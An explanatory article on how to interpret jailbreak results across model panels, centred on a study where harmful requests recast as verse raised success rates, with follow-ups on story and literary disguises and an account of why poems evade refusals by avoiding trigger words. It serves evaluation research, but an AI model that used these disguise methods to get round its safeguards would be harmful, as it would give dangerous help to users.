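Davies calls expert time a rough metric, and the two figures measure partly different things. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes was closer to the time needed to reuse an attack than to find one. Expert time also depends on the experts' skill. Davies says the team's attacks became more sophisticated as defences improved, so seven hours might represent a harder task in a later year.

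One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few high-risk areas. A new version described as harder to jailbreak may therefore be harder only in those areas.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8, while Franco recorded 1,315 harmful completions from the same model in nearly 67,000 attempts, a success rate of about 2 percent. These results are compatible because Franco counted every harmful answer, whereas FAR.AI counted only fixed combinations that worked on most requests in a domain. A combination that worked on 11 percent of requests would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing even the first stage of FAR.AI's test.

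The attacks were also different. Of Franco's 1,315 harmful completions, 1,000 came from searches that adapted to the model's responses, a method FAR.AI left out. Another 235 came from persuasive prompts written separately for each request. The remaining 80 came from 46,956 attempts that used fixed ways of disguising a request, the part of Franco's study most like FAR.AI's test.

Subject matter explains less of the difference. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, while Franco's ten categories also included topics such as misinformation and fraud. But 289 of the 1,315 completions were about cybersecurity, which both studies covered. An attacker who needed help with one cyberattack could have succeeded against Opus 4.8 by adapting a prompt to that request, without finding a template that worked on other requests.

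## What a panel says about models it did not include

A tester who runs a jailbreak on Models A to D and reports that it "works on language models" is also making a claim about Model E, which another developer has not released yet.

### Four claims in one sentence

"This works on language models" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
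| Some model is vulnerable | Confirmed successes on one model, clearly above its baseline |
| The average success rate is high | A rate for every model, and a reason for how much each one counts |
| The attack affects every tested model | On each model, a rise above baseline too large to be chance or judging error |
| The attack will affect the next model | A panel that resembles the next model, and an estimate of how much such models differ |

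A jailbreak that works on Model A still works there after failing on Model D, so testing more models can't refute the first claim. It can refute the third, because a single exception is enough.

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the third. Suppose a panel covers nine randomly chosen providers (the companies that develop the models), and an attack works on models from all nine. Up to 28 percent of all providers could still be immune, by the same calculation as for a model with no successes.

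### Adversarial poetry on 25 models

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues sent harmful requests in verse to 25 models from nine providers. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. They also used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, and sent the original prose versions as a baseline. Each model responded once to each prompt. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

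The handwritten poems succeeded 62 percent of the time on average, ranging from 0 percent on GPT-5 Nano to 100 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the converted requests, the average rose from 8.08 percent in prose to 43.07 percent in verse:

| Provider | Models | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 3 | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.3% | 62.2% |
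| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The study easily supports the claim that some models are vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 handwritten poems, and its answer rate on the converted requests rose from 10 to 67 percent. Judging errors are very unlikely to explain a rise that large.

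The panel's average of 43 percent is high, but it depends on how much each model counts. OpenAI has five models on the panel and Meta has two, so OpenAI has more influence on the average. If every provider counts equally, the average is 46 percent. Someone interested in the risk across all users would weight the models by how much people use them. If OpenAI's models handled 60 percent of all requests and the other eight providers shared the rest equally, the average would be about 26 percent.

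The 62 percent for the handwritten poems is harder to interpret. The results table lists them as the "top 20", which suggests that the researchers chose them from a larger set. If they chose poems that had already worked on some of these models, new poems would probably do worse. The published results also include no prose baseline for these 20 requests.

The third claim is false for the converted requests. According to the paper, poetic wording bypasses safeguards "across all evaluated models", but the success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.27 percent in prose (about 27 requests) to 0.60 percent in verse (about seven), a drop too large to plausibly be chance. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not understand the metaphors well enough to find the harmful request. On GPT-5 Nano, the rate rose from 0.82 to 1.47 percent, an increase of about eight requests that could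 be chance.

The paper's text also doesn't match its results table. The text gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for Anthropic's models on the handwritten poems, but the rates in the table are 10, 35 and 45 percent. The 55 percent may be a mistake, since it is Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of safe responses. Someone who read only the text would think Anthropic's models were much more vulnerable than the table shows.

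"Universal" in the paper's title refers to success across models. A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), defines a universal attack as one with "non-trivial" success rates across all the model families tested, without adaptation to each model. This definition is weaker than the third claim, because a family can pass with only one vulnerable model. It also doesn't require a rise above the baseline, and it doesn't cover families outside the panel.

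Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objects that the study doesn't measure features such as metre and rhyme, uses language models both to write the converted poems and to judge the responses, and doesn't release the poems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the converted poems, was tested on them, and helped judge the responses. The other two judges were also tested. This overlap could distort comparisons between providers with similar results, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 5 percent for Anthropic and 72 percent for DeepSeek.

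### Why 25 models are not 25 independent results

Models from one provider often share training data, safety training and filters, and some share a pretrained base, so their results tend to be similar. In the poetry study, Google's three models all had rates between 64 and 67 percent on the converted requests, and Anthropic's three were all below 10 percent. A tester who had seen two of Google's results would have learned little from the third.

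The correction for repeated responses to one request also works for related models:

effective number of models = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)r ]

The effective number of models in a panel is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the number of models, m is the number from each provider, and r is the correlation between models from the same provider. For a panel of 20 models, four from each of five providers, with r at 0.8, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 6.

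In the poetry study, r is about 0.93 for the converted requests, and the average provider has 2.8 models. The effective number of models is therefore about 9, or one per provider. Testing more models from the same companies would hardly help, because each provider can count for at most 1/r models, which is 1.08 here, however many of its models are tested.

Providers are not fully independent either. One company may train a model on another's outputs, as the developers of Vicuna did with ChatGPT's responses, and many companies train models on the same public data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with about 13 percent for random guesses. With other factors held constant,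 agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even across different companies and architectures.

In a second set of 71 models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. A tester counting companies would have treated the two models as independent.

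These percentages measure wrong exam answers, not jailbreaks, so they don't apply directly to attack success rates. They do suggest that the nine providers in the poetry panel may amount to fewer than nine independent tests. If all nine used similar prose examples to teach their models to refuse, the models could share a weakness to verse that a model trained differently would not have.

### Predicting a tenth provider

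Suppose a tester wants to use the nine provider rates to predict the rate for a tenth. The nine rates have a mean of 46.5 percent and a standard deviation, s, of 25.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average of all such providers is

mean ± t × s / √k

where k is the number of providers and t is 2.31 when there are nine. This gives a range of about 27 to 66 percent. It describes an average, so individual providers can easily fall outside it, as four of the nine do.

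A prediction interval is a range for one new provider:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the square root represents the new provider's difference from the average, and the 1/k represents uncertainty about that average. The resulting interval, −15 to 108 percent, includes impossible values because the formula assumes a bell curve, which has no limits at 0 and 100 percent. The tester can avoid them by converting each rate to log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], calculating the interval on that scale and converting back. The interval is then 2 to 96 percent, so the tester still knows almost nothing about the tenth provider's rate.

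Testing more providers would make the average more precise but would not make the prediction for a new provider much better. With 100 providers and the same standard deviation, the margin for the average would shrink from 20 points to 5, but the margin for a new provider would shrink only from 62 points to 51.

Even this wide interval depends on doubtful assumptions. One is that the nine providers are a random sample of those the tester cares about, but the researchers chose well-known companies, and a start-up that does little safety training may be very different. Another is that the tenth provider's models are tested with the same requests, judges and settings. The interval is also for the average of that provider's models, and a single model could differ from that average.

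The uneven spread of the rates also makes prediction difficult. Seven providers have rates between 35 and 72 percent, and two are below 10. If there are two groups, a tenth provider will probably resemble the seven but might resemble the two. Nine providers are too few to estimate the chance of the second outcome precisely, since the Wilson interval for two out of nine runs from 6 to 55 percent.

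A simpler prediction, which doesn't assume a bell curve, treats the ten providers as exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the one left untested. The tenth provider then has a one in ten chance of having the highest result and the same chance of having the lowest, so it has an 80 percent chance of falling between the current extremes of 5 and 72 percent. This still assumes that the tenth provider comes from the same population as the others.

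### Why 60,000 responses did not help

The poetry study collected about 60,000 responses, but its results can barely predict the rate for a provider it did not test. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same problem in research on language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains Clark's argument with an example of two experimenters.

Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter happens to pick easy nouns and hard verbs, tests them on many people, and finds that people do significantly better with nouns. Another happens to pick hard nouns and easy verbs and finds the opposite. Each result is true of the words in that experiment, and recruiting more people would make both experimenters more confident. They mistakenly treat the chosen words as fixed, as if any other words would have given the same result. They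 should have treated the words as random, meaning a sample from a larger set.

The same paper shows how much the choice of items can matter for a language model. GPT-4 had to count how often a word appeared in a list of 20. It was right 48.2 percent of the time when the list contained "mango" and "peach", and 29.6 percent of the time when it contained "airedale" and "aspidistra". With 500 trials per condition, the margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points, but that margin applies only to lists of "mango" and "peach", not to lists of other words.

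A panel includes at least two samples, one of requests and one of models. For the handwritten poems, the average success rate has a margin of error of about 8 points from the choice of 20 poems and about 20 points from the choice of nine providers. Collecting more responses from the same models to the same poems would not reduce either margin.

Treating items as random is not always necessary. *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'* (Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers, 1999) discusses controlling differences between items by matching them. The poetry study matches its converted requests by giving every model the same 1,200 in both prose and verse. This prevents a model's rate from rising just because its poems contained easier requests, but it does not add providers to the panel.

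Treating the models as fixed can also be reasonable. Messing does so because researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalise to a wider population. A company choosing between three models, for example, needs to know about those three. Treating the models as fixed becomes a mistake only when the report makes claims about models in general.

### A model with random effects

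A tester who does want to generalise can use a statistical model with random effects for providers, models and requests. For the converted poems, it could be

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = μ + a_provider + a_model + a_request + v × (β + b_provider + b_model + b_request)

where p is the probability that a response is harmful, and v is 1 for verse and 0 for prose. μ sets the general level in prose, and the three a terms describe how providers, models and requests differ from it. β is the average effect of verse, and the b terms describe how that effect varies. Software estimates how widely each kind of term varies. To predict a new provider's rate, it draws new values for the provider and model terms from those distributions many times and looks at the spread of the results.

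The b terms let the effect of verse differ between providers. Leaving them out would mean assuming that verse raises the odds of success by the same factor for every provider. The average effect would then look very precise, and the predicted range for a tenth provider would be much too narrow.

Random effects also pull uncertain estimates towards the average, so a provider with little data gets a less extreme estimate. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of seven models on about 18 benchmarks and in 54 languages, uses random effects because it has hundreds of combinations to estimate, and a separate fixed estimate for each would be unstable. It leaves out the three-way combination of model, benchmark and language because it has only one observation of each, so a real effect would look the same as noise. Similarly, the poetry study has only one response per prompt, so we can't tell whether a model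 has a particular weakness to one poem or just happened to answer it that time.

The method can't make up for having too few providers. An estimate of variation between providers is very rough when it comes from only nine rates. If the sample standard deviation is 25 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 17 to 49. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats six models as a sample from a wider population and warns that its estimate of the variation between them is substantially imprecise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as descriptive and not to generalise beyond the tested models. That advice would apply to a panel of six models from two providers if models from the same provider behave alike.

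### Leaving out one provider at a time

The tester can check a prediction method without waiting for a new provider. They remove all of one provider's models, predict that provider's rate from the others, compare the prediction with the real rate, and repeat this for every provider.

The simplest way to predict a provider's rate in the poetry data is to average the rates of the other eight. This prediction is almost exactly right for Meta, but it gives 52 percent for Anthropic, whose actual rate is 5 percent. The average error across the nine providers is about 23 percentage points.

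If the tester leaves out one model at a time and predicts its rate from the other models by the same provider, the average error is only about 7 points. This is a fair test for predicting another model of the same generation from a provider already on the panel, but it would make predictions for a new provider look three times as accurate as they are.

The check also exposes predictors that only seem to work. Providers with higher rates in prose tended to have higher rates in verse, with a correlation of 0.65. A line fitted to all nine providers predicts their verse rates with an average error of 17 points, compared with 20 points when the overall average is used for every provider. But when each provider is predicted from a line fitted to the other eight, the average error is 22 points, even with one impossible prediction capped at 100 percent. Ignoring the prose rates gives about the same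 error.

### Newer models and new providers

The lab behind the poetry study has published three follow-ups. They show whether the study's findings held up on other models or with related attacks, but they are not independent replications.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tested prose and verse versions of the MLCommons requests on Qwen3-14B, which was not on the original panel. Verse raised the success rate from 10.4 percent to 46.9 percent. This confirms that verse works on a third Qwen model, although the two on the panel had averaged 62 percent. The average of all nine providers was a much better prediction, but this was a coincidence and is no reason to ignore what we know about a provider. The paper calls Qwen3-14B "representative", but the researchers chose it because it was the largest open-weight model that fitted their computing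 budget.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* tested a related attack, which hides the request in a short story, on the same 25 models and Gemini 3 Pro. The average success rate was 71.3 percent. The two models that poems had barely affected were also vulnerable to stories. The attack succeeded 38 percent of the time on GPT-5 Nano, which had answered none of the handwritten poems, and 33 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate of any model tested. Several tables are labeled as covering only the ten best prompts, so the average may be too high for stories in general.

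The third follow-up can be used to test predictions for new providers. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tried five literary and scholarly disguises, none of them poetry, mostly on newer models. They report results for 31 models, including some from three providers that were not in the poetry panel. The other nine providers averaged 58 percent, while MiniMax had a rate of 29 percent, ByteDance 67 percent and Z.ai 74 percent. Using the average to predict these three rates would have been off by 29, 9 and 16 points.

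All three newcomers were vulnerable, as the fourth claim implies, but to very different degrees. The judges also had instructions to call a response unsafe when in doubt, which probably raised every rate.

The benchmark also shows that a provider's result may not last. OpenAI's average rose from 9 percent with verse to 42 percent in the benchmark, and xAI's rose from 35 to 66 percent, while Qwen's fell from 62 to 42 percent. Both the models and the attacks had changed, so we can't attribute these shifts to the models alone. GPT-OSS-120B, which appeared in both tests, went from 9 percent with verse to 56 percent with the new disguises, so the attacks explain part of OpenAI's rise. The correlation between models from the same provider was about 0.74 in the benchmark, lower than the 0.93 for verse, so the effective number of models has to be recalculated for each attack.

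One company's newer models can also change in a different direction from its rivals'. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) repeated a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful views when asked, without a jailbreak. In August 2025, even the model that tried least often did so in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. Six months later, the rate was near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. A forecast based on the older models' average would have been wrong about all three.

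### When a few models are enough

Some researchers would say that we don't need to count providers if we know why an attack works. A chemist can predict that an iron bar will rust without testing a random sample of bars. On this view, a few varied models are enough to confirm the mechanism, and the mechanism then supports the claim about other models.

Panel results can apply to a model outside the panel when the tester can check whether that model has the feature the attack depends on. Suppose five products use the same input filter, which fails to read a certain file format. Tests on two of them would be good evidence about the other three, even if all five have different language models behind the filter. A sixth product with a different filter would need its own test.

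A few models may also be enough when models hardly differ on the thing being measured. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages in a conversation bias the judgments of 12 models. Differences between models accounted for only 2.6 percent of the variation in the results, and differences between items accounted for 6.6 percent, so adding items would probably have been more useful than adding models. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, which studied how well models keep track of where information came from, differences between models accounted for 36 percent. A tester can't know which case applies without first trying several models from different providers.

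A tester who knows the mechanism behind an attack may be able to predict that an untested model is vulnerable, but not how vulnerable it is. All the models in Gray Swan's competition shared the weakness behind indirect prompt injections, yet the highest attack success rate was 17 times the lowest. To predict the rate for a new model, the tester also needs data on how much models vary.

Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster DW that it remained unclear why verse was so effective. Sorokoletova and colleagues later offered a partial answer by adding and removing poetic features in 30 pairs of prompts on Qwen3-14B. Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme made it answer 7 of the 30 prose requests. But in all seven, adding rhyme had also replaced words that normally trigger a refusal. They conclude that no single poetic device is responsible,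 and that the poems work by accumulating unusual features that avoid such words.

That explanation comes from a small experiment on one model, so it can't yet replace a broad panel, but a few well-chosen models could test it. If the missing words explain the effect, putting them back into the poems should remove most of it on vulnerable models from several providers, such as DeepSeek, Google and Mistral. If it does, a tester could check how much Model E's refusals depend on those words, which would be more informative than its developer's absence from the original panel.
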